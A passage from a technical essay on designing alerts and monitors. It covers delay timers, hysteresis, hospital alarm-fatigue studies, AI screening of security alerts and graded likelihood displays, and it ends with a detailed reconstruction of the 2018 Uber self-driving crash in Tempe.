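A delay timer is the simplest check. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes a version for monitoring business processes. The monitor raises an alert only if the estimated probability of a bad outcome stays above a threshold for a set number of events in a row. The paper treats the delay and threshold as settings to choose together, which is sensible because a system that waits longer can use a lower threshold.

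Suppose each reading detects a real danger 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and that errors are independent between readings. Each positive reading then multiplies the odds of danger by 90. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, an alert has a 0.9% chance of being real after one positive reading, 45% after two and 98.6% after three.

If an alert requires three positive readings in a row, one missed reading breaks the run. A *k*-of-*n* rule tolerates some missed readings by requiring, for example, any three positive readings out of five.

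| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1% | 90% |
| Three in a row | 0.01³ = 0.0001% | 0.9³ = 73% at the first opportunity |
| Three of five | about 0.001% | 99% |

The last detection figure adds the chances of exactly three, four and five positive readings:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

Three in a row is better than the 73% suggests. If the danger persists, the rule gets more chances and catches 87% of dangers within the same five readings. It also produces fewer false alarms than three of five. A monitor that takes one reading a second and alerts on any positive would raise more than 800 false alarms a day. Three of five would cut that to about one every two days, and three in a row to about one every twelve days.

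Whether to wait for a second reading depends on how often the delay would make the response too late. With the costs used above, alerting after a single positive reading has an expected false-alarm cost of about one unit, and waiting saves nearly all of it. But there is a 0.9% chance that the danger is real, in which case a late response costs 1,000 units. If later readings would still catch the danger, waiting has the lower expected cost as long as the delay would make the response too late in fewer than about 11% of real cases. Waiting is therefore clearly justified for a slowly filling tank but not for a mid-air conflict.

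### Errors that repeat

All these figures assume independent errors, but a loose sensor that has just given one false reading will probably give another. Suppose a false reading has a 50% chance of being followed by a second, and the second a 50% chance of being followed by a third. Requiring three positive readings in a row then gives a false alarm 0.25% of the time, 2,500 times the figure in the table. After three positive readings, the probability of real danger is about 3% instead of 98.6%.

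Misses can repeat as well. If a sensor cannot detect one kind of danger, and that kind makes up a tenth of the total, the sensor may still detect 90% of dangers on average. But a rule that requires three positive readings out of five will also detect 90%, not 99%, because the sensor will miss that kind of danger on every reading.

Hospital records show that alerts come in clusters. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) simulated alerts from 962 patients' records. A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. With an alert limit of 90% and a 15-second delay, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the alert rate, while 61% of the three-hour periods had no alerts. Some of this clustering must have occurred because some patients were more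 ill. But a designer who assumed the same independent error rate for everyone would misjudge both the patients with few alerts and those with many.

Where errors repeat, consulting a separate source, as the missile-warning officers did in 1980, is worth more than taking further readings.

Changes of label can keep a delay timer from finishing. Suppose a camera labels an object in the road "vehicle", then "bicycle", then "vehicle" again. Every reading shows an obstacle, but if the software requires three readings with the same label and restarts its count at each change, it may never raise the alert. If the camera detected the object every time but picked among three labels at random, a given set of three readings would agree only one time in nine. Counting every reading that shows an obstacle, whatever its label, fixes this. Designers should also check whether one delay follows another, since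 Uber's test car in Tempe had a one-second hold on braking as well as changing labels.

### Separate thresholds for on and off

A reading that hovers around a limit can repeatedly trigger and clear an alert. Process engineers call this chattering and reduce it with hysteresis, which uses one threshold to start the alert and a lower one to end it. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a chemical plant that uses AI agents to help run the process. In that plant, an alert for a high reading starts when the reading reaches a limit *L* and clears only when it falls below *L* − *h*.

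If the limit is 10 bar and the hysteresis band *h* is 0.5 bar, an alert raised at 10 bar clears only when the pressure falls below 9.5 bar. A pressure that wobbles between 9.8 and 10.1 bar then produces one continuous alert instead of a new alert and cancellation with every wobble. Unlike a delay timer, hysteresis lets the first alert through immediately, but it delays the cancellation, so an operator may keep responding for a while after the pressure has returned to normal. If *h* is too large, the alert can stay on through ordinary operation and lose most of its value as a warning.

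The same plant shows that taking time to check is safest when an automatic system will act at once if people take too long. Its alert limits lie below its protective limits, so a worsening fault first raises an alert, then triggers an automatic interlock and finally stops the plant. Acknowledging the alert does not switch off the interlock.

### What delays would do to hospital alerts

Much of the evidence on delay timers comes from intensive care. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) includes a study that Görges and two colleagues first published in 2009. An observer spent 200 hours over 24 days in a 12-bed unit at the University of Utah, watching 22 patients on ventilators and recording each alert, who was in the room and what they did.

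The observer recorded 1,214 alerts, about six an hour. Staff acted on 23% of them during the alert or within five minutes of its end. For 41%, a qualified person was present but took no action, or someone silenced the alert from the nursing station. For the other 36%, nobody qualified came. Half the alerts lasted 17 seconds or less, and 34% ended on their own with no staff in the room.

From these durations, the researchers calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed 51% of the alerts that led to no action, and a 19-second delay 67%. If the equipment had also been able to recognise routine care, such as washing a patient or clearing the airway, the number of these alerts would have fallen from 934 to 274.

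The delay would make every remaining alert, including the most urgent, sound 19 seconds later. The researchers did not try it on patients, so the study cannot show whether nurses would have responded better or whether anyone would have come to harm. An alert that nobody answered may also have been real. In 77 cases staff solved the problem before the alert ended, so some alerts were short because somebody responded to them. In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a physician's commentary on the study, Pierson (2009) suggests that a delay might be safe if alerts for crucial events, such as a stopped heart or stopped breathing, still sounded at once.

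An earlier study, *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1998), gives a better idea of what a delay removes. It used recordings from 200 patients who had just had surgery. With a limit of 90%, the oximeters would have raised 1,535 alerts, 830 true and 705 false. A delay of 18 seconds cut the total by about 82%, or roughly 1,260 alerts. Since only 705 were false, the delay must have removed at least 550 true alerts, about two-thirds of the true alerts.

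That may have been less serious than it sounds, because those drops lasted less than 18 seconds and a nurse would often have arrived to find the patient already better. But a delay timer filters alerts by how long an episode lasts, not by whether the alert is true, so it helps only to the extent that short episodes are harmless.

Requiring a larger drop in oxygen before raising an alert did more obvious harm. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, randomly assigned 647 recovery-room patients to an alert limit of 90% or 85%. The lower limit produced 395 alerts instead of 1,007, but 20% of patients in that group had oxygen levels at or below 90% for more than a minute, compared with 11% in the other group. The share of false alarms hardly changed, at 28% against 33%.

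The researchers calculated that keeping the 90% limit and adding a 15-second delay would have cut alerts as much as loosening the limit did. This is a good reason to try a delay first, though the trial tested only the limits. The trial also supports acting early, because the patients whose monitors alerted sooner did better.

The calculated reductions are large in every setting. The trauma figures come from 316,688 alerts, as summarised in *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023).

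| Setting | Delay | Calculated reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma resuscitation | 2 s | 25% |
| Trauma resuscitation | 5 s | 49% |
| After surgery (1998 study) | 6 s | Almost 50% |
| After surgery (1998 study) | 18 s | About 82% |
| Recovery room (1997 study) | 15 s | 60% |
| Intensive care | 14 s | 51% of alerts that led to no action |
| Intensive care | 19 s | 67% of alerts that led to no action |

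Hospitals can combine a delay with a looser limit. Jacques and Williams (2016) report in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* that combining changed settings with delays reduces alerts the most, by more than 80% in one study. Lansdowne and colleagues simulated moving from a 90% oxygen limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay, and found that this cut alerts by 62%. The remaining alerts were also more likely to mark a lasting problem, as the share in which oxygen recovered within a minute fell from 71% to 27%. Lansdowne and colleagues warn that loosening the limit or lengthening the delay further could slow the response to events that matter.

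*Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, a randomised crossover study in newborn intensive care, provides some evidence from real use. It found that looser alert settings greatly reduced the number and duration of alerts without compromising safety. A machine was already adjusting the babies' oxygen, much as the interlock protects the chemical plant, so the result may not hold where a nurse has to make every adjustment.

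### Screening security alerts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' computer networks for attacks, do more than delay alerts. They keep their detectors sensitive and add a second stage of review before alerts reach the analysts. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) surveyed the use of AI for this second stage, drawing on 87 core studies.

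The screening model suppresses as many alerts as it can without missing more than a set share of real attacks. According to the survey, this limit is usually below 2%. One large centre could link only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to real attacks.

When very few alerts are real, even a good filter leaves analysts with mostly false alerts. Suppose that 100 of a million alerts are real. A filter that suppresses 90% of the alerts and loses 2 of the real ones leaves 100,000 alerts, of which 98 are real. Precision rises about tenfold but is still only about 0.1%.

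DeepCASE groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It reportedly cut analysts' workload by more than 90% while underestimating the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. Another system, at a single organisation, was reported to keep 99.6% of the most critical alerts.

But the evidence behind such systems is thin. Only 9 of the 87 studies used real alert data or took place in a working centre, and only one tested its method in more than one environment. The survey finds that models trained in one centre consistently fail to carry over to others. Five of the nine field studies concern filtering, and Ndichu and colleagues disclose that they were involved in three of those.

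Security monitoring also differs from oxygen monitoring because attackers adapt. An attacker who learns how the filter works can design an attack that it will classify as harmless, and few of the studies tested for this. A filter's past record may therefore be a poor guide to its performance against someone who has studied it.

Screening can also take more time than it saves. The survey proposes dividing the time an analyst needs without AI by the time needed with it. The time with AI includes running the model, checking its answer, switching between tools and doing any remaining investigation. If an alert takes 10 minutes by hand and these four steps take 1, 5, 1 and 4 minutes, the ratio is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, so the centre would work faster without the model.

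### What the filter throws away

The most serious objection to checking first is that wrongly suppressed alerts are hard to notice. People annoyed by a false alarm may complain until an engineer fixes it, but nobody complains about a real alert that the filter suppressed, at least until the harm appears, and even then people may not trace it back to the filter. Designers therefore nearly always face pressure to suppress more. Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who adopt blanket suppression rules, creating blind spots that a skilled attacker can use.

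Regularly reviewing a random sample of discarded alerts, as defenders of filtering recommend, is good practice, but it reveals little when real danger is rare. In the example above, the filter discards 900,000 alerts, of which 2 are real. An analyst who reviews 1,000 of them will almost certainly find neither. As a rule of thumb, finding no real alerts in a random sample of *n* shows with 95% confidence that their true share is below 3/*n*. Finding none in 1,000 is therefore compatible with as many as 2,700 suppressed attacks.

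Planted tests are much more efficient. If a security team stages 150 attacks and the filter suppresses none of the resulting alerts, the same rule puts the filter's miss rate below 2%, the usual limit. The staged attacks must resemble real ones, though, and real attacks may change. The team should also keep the suppressed alerts so that, when it discovers an attack another way, it can check whether the filter suppressed an alert about it.

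The other objection is that checking uses up time the operator needs. Here the reply is to cap the delay:

longest check = time until harm − time to respond − time for the response to work

Suppose a tank will overflow in ten minutes. If the operator needs three minutes to respond and the pump needs four to lower the level, the monitor has three minutes to check before raising an alert. Designers should base this calculation on the shortest plausible time until harm, not the average. If no time is left for checking, the monitor should alert at once.

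The cap need not be the same for every alert. The European Patent Office's *Controlling an Alarm in a Medical Instrument* (2013) describes a delay that shortens as a reading moves further from normal, so a slight dip must last longer than a deep one before the alarm sounds. It describes a design and gives no evidence that patients do better. Operators need to know about any delay. Har-El's *Subclause 6.4*, on the disclosure of delays in medical alarm systems, acknowledges that some are long enough to matter clinically. A nurse who doesn't know that an alert was delayed by 19 seconds may misjudge how long the patient has been in trouble.

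The time available also depends on what the operator can do. In one set of 66 robot failures, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found only 14 in which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on from any point they tested. The number rose to 34 when they added a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, backed away and tried again. In the other 32, neither option offered a reasonable chance at any tested point, so an earlier alert would have helped only by letting someone stop the attempt sooner.

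## The case for graded alerts and operator judgement

Filters and delay timers keep some alerts from reaching the operator. Supporters of graded alerts would rather show the operator the evidence. A graded display shows how likely and how serious the danger is, updates both as readings arrive, and leaves the decision to the operator. A monitor may estimate a 3% chance of danger in one case and 90% in another, and a yes-or-no alert hides that difference. The operator also often knows things the monitor cannot measure, such as that a technician is working on the sensor.

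*Reducing alarm fatigue* (Hussain, Dewey and Weibel, 2017) retells a case from 2010. An intensive-care patient kept pulling off a pulse oximeter, which set off an alert each time, and the staff stopped paying attention to these obviously false alarms. Then the patient's heart rate and breathing rate began to rise while the oxygen level fell. Alerts sounded for an hour without a response, until the patient stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. The staff's knowledge of the patient explained the early alerts but not the later ones, when three measurements were changing together. If the display had given this combination a higher grade, someone might have come to the bed sooner.

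### Likelihood displays

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood display in 1988 and tested it with only four participants. The monitor has several thresholds instead of one, and each range between them gets its own colour, sound or wording. The two grades of TCAS alert, traffic and resolution advisories, differ from this because they mainly reflect the time left, not the likelihood of danger. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that the likelihood display improved responses to alerts when the participants' other task was difficult, but did not improve performance on that other task.

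*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested how many alert grades are useful. In the study, 44 master's students ran a simulated chemical plant, calculating orders for chemicals while a monitor checked 100 containers of the finished product, about 30 of them faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, using only the monitor's output. They lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless repair.

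The monitor was equally good in all three groups, but the displays divided its alerts differently. Every display also had a green light for "no alert".

| Display | Colour | Alerts | Real faults (approx.) | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three-state | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Three-state | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four-state | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Four-state | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
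| Four-state | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Fewer than half the alerts on the two-state display were real, so a participant who calculated perfectly would have ignored them all and missed 30 faults. With either graded display, acting only on red alerts would have cut the errors to 18, with 2 needless repairs and 16 missed faults.

The students also made fewer errors with each added grade, and the type of display accounted for 71% of the variation in errors. Needless repairs clearly fell, but the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. If students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, the averages in the table imply about 14, 13 and 10 missed faults, so there may have been a reduction that a study of 44 people was too small to detect.

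Students with four states acted on most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so the display worked like a two-state one with a higher threshold. Wiczorek and colleagues recognised that the higher threshold, not the grading, might explain the improvement. In a later test by their laboratory, a two-state display with that threshold led to fewer missed faults than any of the others. People using it acted on virtually every alert, which more than made up for the extra faults that the monitor missed. This result supports the case for fewer, more dependable alerts.

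### Where grading helped and where it did not

Grading helped most when faults were rare. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) had 40 students fly a simple simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a monitor warned of engine faults. When the probability of a fault was 10%, graded alerts raised students' response accuracy from 0.51 to 0.77. At 90%, accuracy was 0.50 with or without grading, because students responded to nearly every alert, real or false. The experiment measured only whether students opened an alert for more information, not whether they then dealt with the engine correctly.

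Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from graded alerts in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. The graded alerts added a middle level for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, which were the hardest cases to judge. In the first experiment, grading did not help pilots identify conflicts, and their joystick errors were about 7% larger. They responded faster with graded alerts when the joystick task was easy but slower when it was hard. In the second experiment, which used a lower threshold, grading made pilots less accurate when the joystick task was hard.

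The lower threshold seemed to matter far more than the extra grade. Sensitivity measures how well the pilots separated dangerous cases from harmless ones, with zero meaning they were guessing. It was 1.89 in the first experiment and 3.38 in the second. The two experiments used different pilots, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large difference.

Graded alerts worsened performance in one part of an experiment reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026). Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for forbidden items with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" to the basic "Danger" and "Safe". The type of alert made no significant difference at 70% or 80% reliability. At 90%, students with graded alerts had a sensitivity of 1.87, compared with 2.56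 for the aid alone. The less definite wording may have encouraged them to overrule an aid that was usually right. Only six students worked at each level, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

With two-state alerts, Zhou's students did better than the aid alone at every level of reliability, by about 70% when it was least reliable and 11% when it was most reliable. Human judgement added most when the aid was least reliable, but these students could inspect the bag themselves. In another version of the container task, participants could open a picture that settled whether the container was faulty. Errors fell sharply with both kinds of alert, and graded alerts no longer led to greater accuracy than two-state alerts. People with graded alerts still got more of their other work done, because they checked fewer red alerts.

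A grade can improve a decision only if it could change the response. If a missed fault in the container task were ten times as bad as a needless repair, participants should repair whenever the chance of a fault exceeded 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even the yellow alerts, at 18%, are above that threshold. Participants should then act on every alert, and the colours would help only in choosing which to answer first.

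### Adding up the harm over every label

The same reasoning applies when a monitor changes the label on something it has detected. The operator should not ask only what the most likely label is, but how much harm to expect across all the possible labels:

expected harm of not acting = Σ P(label) × P(harm if that label is right) × cost of that harm

As with a single alert, acting is worthwhile if this total exceeds the loss from acting. Each label can have its own loss, since hitting a cyclist is usually worse than hitting a parked lorry at the same low speed.

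Suppose a driverless car detects an object ahead and then revises its label probabilities:

| Label | Chance of a collision path | Probability at first | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Unknown | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Bicycle | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The top label changes from "vehicle" to "bicycle". The overall chance of a collision path hardly moves:

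before: 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.32

after: 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.34

If a collision does 1,000 units of harm and braking does 1, the expected harm of not braking rises from 320 to 340. The car should brake in both cases, and there is no reason to wait for the label to stop changing.

The danger can also change a lot while the top label stays the same. Suppose the software gives a 95% probability to an empty bag and 5% to a pedestrian, and a pedestrian would be on a collision path 30% of the time. If the pedestrian's probability rises to 40%, the label is still "bag", but the chance of hitting someone has risen from 1.5% to 12%. An operator whose display showed only the top label would not see this increase.

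"Probably a bag" is also not enough to justify releasing the brakes. If the errors are weighted as before, the probability of a pedestrian would have to fall below 1 in 300.

Hussain and colleagues point out a difficulty with using costs to set a monitor's threshold. The formula gives the best threshold for the whole team to act on, but people adjust their own thresholds in response to the monitor's. A designer would need to know how people adjust, then work backwards to the right setting. Hussain and colleagues searched the literature for a rigorous mathematical model of this and found none.

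### Why repeated labels add little

Labelling errors tend to repeat, as false readings from a loose sensor do. A camera that labels an object ten times a second gets nearly the same picture each time, so successive labels from one sensor are not independent evidence.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after two labels are

prior odds × [P(first label if bicycle) / P(first label if not)] × [P(second label if bicycle, given the first) / P(second label if not, given the first)]

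It is a mistake to judge a second label without accounting for the first. Suppose an object has a 20% chance of being a bicycle, and the software labels 80% of bicycles and 20% of other objects "bicycle". One such label raises the chance to 50%. If the label repeats in the next picture 95% of the time for bicycles and 90% of the time for other objects, the repeat raises the chance only to about 51%.

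| Labels so far | Chance of a bicycle if labels were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 50% | 50% |
| Bicycle, bicycle | 80% | 51% |
| Bicycle, bicycle, bicycle | 94% | 53% |
| Bicycle, other | 20% | 33% |

Software that assumes successive labels are independent calculates far too high a confidence when a label repeats, and in this example it also adjusts its estimate too much when the label changes. A clearly different view of the object would add much more information.

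### What to show after a change

An operator who finds a yellow alert where there was a red one needs to know the first label, the current label, the reason for the change and the time left. The reason is the easiest to leave out and often the most important. Suppose a monitor on a pressurised tank changes "overpressure" to "sensor fault":

| Display item | Other gauges disagree | Gauge goes silent |
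|---|---|---|
| First label | Overpressure | Overpressure |
| Current label | Sensor fault | Sensor fault |
| Reason | Two other gauges read normal | Gauge stopped reporting |
| Time left if the first label was right | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The operator has good grounds for standing down if two other gauges read normal, but if the only gauge has stopped reporting, the pressure may still be rising. The countdown should be based on the first label, because one based on the new label would disappear just when the operator needed to know how much time was left to check.

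Hussain and colleagues sketched two displays for a hospital monitor that reclassifies a patient as more or less seriously ill. One suggests new alert limits, which the nurse can accept or edit. The other changes the limits itself and offers an undo button. Both give a reason, which could be a diagram of the monitor's decision rule, the last few steps of that rule, or a sentence such as "The patient has six medications."

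They prefer a silent banner that stays on the screen until the nurse deals with it, because they do not consider this kind of reclassification urgent and too many minor interruptions can put patients at risk. They would not let a monitor change its limits without telling the nurse, since a patient might then decline slowly without anyone noticing. They tested neither display, and a silent banner would not suit an urgent alert, such as a warning that a tank has six minutes left.

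### Bad probabilities, ignored grades and lost time

The expected-harm rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the cases to which the monitor assigns a 30% chance of danger should turn out to be dangerous. A monitor can lose its calibration when it is moved to a setting where danger is more or less common. For example, if engineers calibrate it where 1 case in 100 is dangerous and then install it where 1 in 10,000 is, a displayed probability of 50% will correspond to an actual probability of about 1% unless someone corrects for the change.

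Calibration is hardest to check where it matters most. In the braking example, the car should stop braking only when the chance of a collision falls below 1 in 1,000. By the 3/*n* rule for discarded alerts, engineers would need about 3,000 cases with a given reading, none of them dangerous, to show that the risk at that reading is this low.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that badly chosen confidence displays can be worse than plain ones, based on a simulation of security staff deciding which alerts to escalate. It attributes this to displays that amplified overconfidence and thresholds that were set too high.

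Even with good probabilities, operators may learn to ignore the middle grade. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the container task in which people acted on 99% of red alerts but only 31% of yellow ones. About 29% of the yellow alerts were real, so people responded roughly as often as the alerts were right. Clark and Bustamante call this probability matching. It is a poor policy when nothing else distinguishes one alert from another. Ignoring every yellow alert would be wrong 29% of the time and matching would be wrong 41% of the time, so ignoring them all is better if both kinds of error are equally serious. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the operator should answer every yellow alert.

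The students who ignored yellow alerts therefore acted sensibly, given how the experimenters scored them. The same habit could be disastrous in a plant where a missed fault might kill someone. Designers can reduce the risk by attaching an action to the middle grade, such as "check the second gauge within two minutes", so that operators don't have to work out how to respond to "possible".

Judgement also takes time. Pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study took about nine seconds on average to respond to a conflict, whereas TCAS allows five seconds for the first manoeuvre. The traffic display they used was meant to predict conflicts further ahead than TCAS does, so nine seconds was not necessarily too slow. But it would use up much of the warning time in a close encounter, and the pilots were slowest with some graded alerts when they were busiest.

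### A simple rule for ranking patients

A monitor can save some of that time by ranking cases with a rule simple enough for the operator to follow. Hussain and colleagues looked for such a rule in an intensive-care unit in the southeastern United States. Seventeen nurses gave 54 ratings of how ill their patients were, from 1 (ready to transfer) to 5 (unlikely to survive). The researchers then built short sequences of yes-or-no questions, known as fast-and-frugal trees, to predict which patients the nurses would rate 3 or higher. The simplest tree used only one question, whether the patient was on a ventilator. Others also included questions about intravenous drips or whether the patient had more than five medications.

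The trees agreed with the nurses about 77% of the time. Conventional statistical models using the same information scored between 71% and 81%, and none of the differences was significant. Classing every patient as seriously ill would have scored 57%. The ventilator question alone did as well as all three together, though 54 ratings are too few to show that the other two add nothing.

A nurse can see why such a rule put one patient first and can spot its mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer it to an equally accurate formula. But the researchers tested whether the rule agreed with nurses, not whether it predicted what happened to patients. The rule also ranks patients rather than alerts, and a patient on a ventilator can set off a false alarm while one who seems to be recovering can stop breathing. The rule could help estimate each patient's base rate, but the monitor would still have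 to evaluate the evidence behind each alert.

Hussain and colleagues also suggest that the rule should be inaccurate enough to keep nurses from trusting it completely. It would be safer to make the rule as accurate as possible and use regular drills to keep nurses checking it, because a drill does not put a real patient in the wrong place in the queue.

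## Does a changed label mean less danger?

A monitor may change a label because it has new information about the danger or because something has gone wrong with its data. An operator who sees only the new label cannot tell which. In each of the three accidents below, the monitor's output became milder or less consistent while the danger stayed the same or grew.

### The label sequence in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

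The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown | Stationary |
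| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
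| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the label to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It made no such prediction for an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. The software also used the object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the label changed.

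Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second. One second later the distance is 4.6 metres. Software that has kept both positions can calculate that the person will reach the path in about 3.3 seconds. If the software discards the first position because the label has changed, it has only the second, and the object appears to be standing still 4.6 metres from the path.

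Stable labels alone might not have saved the woman in Tempe. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted just long enough for the software to build up a little history, but the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Driscoll (2019) questioned the preoccupation with labels and suggested that a car needs only two classes, objects it must not hit and objects it can, such as blown snow or plastic bags. Two classes would have been enough in Tempe, provided the software kept the object's history. But a car still has to tell a bag from a child, and labels do help to predict movement. A parked lorry and a pedestrian at the kerb may both be stationary, but the pedestrian is more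 likely to step into the road. The safer design is to base the prediction on where the object has been and use the label to adjust it.

### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.

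The software then suppressed braking for one second, regardless of how little time was left. Uber had added this pause because it feared needless braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

After that second, the software would apply its maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it, so the software planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman.

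### What earlier braking would have achieved

Suppose the car had begun to brake at 1.2 seconds. It was travelling at 43.2 miles an hour, or 19.3 metres a second, and the recorded speeds put the point of impact about 22.3 metres ahead. If the deceleration builds up at a steady rate *j* from an initial speed *v*, then after *t* seconds

speed = *v* − ½*jt*²

distance covered = *vt* − *jt*³/6

Uber's old limit on *j* was 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², but the car would have reached the woman after about 1.23 seconds. It would have slowed by only 3.8 m/s and hit her at about 35 miles an hour.

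After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³. The brakes would then have reached 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, with the car 6.6 metres further on and travelling at 18.1 metres a second. Over the remaining 15.7 metres,

final speed = √(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) = 10.4 metres a second

or about 23 miles an hour. Tempe police found that the car could actually brake at 0.92 *g* on that road, well above Uber's cap, so the table includes this as well.

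| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Energy compared with the real crash |
|---|---|---|
| None until the last moment, as happened | 39 mph | 100% |
| Builds up at 5 m/s³, capped at 7 m/s² | 35 mph | 79% |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³, capped at 7 m/s² | 23 mph | 36% |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³, capped at 0.92 *g* | 16 mph | 16% |

These figures assume that the brakes responded instantly, that the car was not already slowing, and that the woman stayed in its path. In fact, the car was slowing slightly for a turn ahead. Braking would have delayed the car by at most 0.4 seconds, and she would have walked about half a metre in that time. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the two speeds under the 7 m/s² cap would rise to about 38 and 28 miles an hour.

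Removing the pause would therefore have achieved little while the old limit on braking remained. Better predictions would have achieved much more, because the software would have recognised the hazard earlier. When the software first labelled the object a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even under the old limit.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated what its system would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman walked and assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Its braking began 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency.

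### What Uber changed, and what the crash does not show

Uber's revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and it accounts for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppresses braking, and it brakes hard even when that can only make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car.

Uber then ran the crash data through the new software. In the simulation, the system labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her.

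The simulation is good evidence that the full set of changes would have prevented this crash, but we can't tell from it how much each change contributed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the simulated software included other changes, and Uber had planned some of the improvements before the crash. If the new system labelled the woman correctly from the start, keeping her history across labels may have made little difference in the simulation.

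Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. It was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. False alarms might be more common at 45 miles an hour, because the software has to decide about objects much further away.

The Tempe crash was not a case of alert fatigue either, because the operator had no usable alert to ignore. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, she was looking down towards the phone on which she was streaming a video.

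The NTSB attributed the operator's inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The changing labels did not make the crash inevitable, but they meant that the software failed as well as the operator.

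### A side impact in San Francisco

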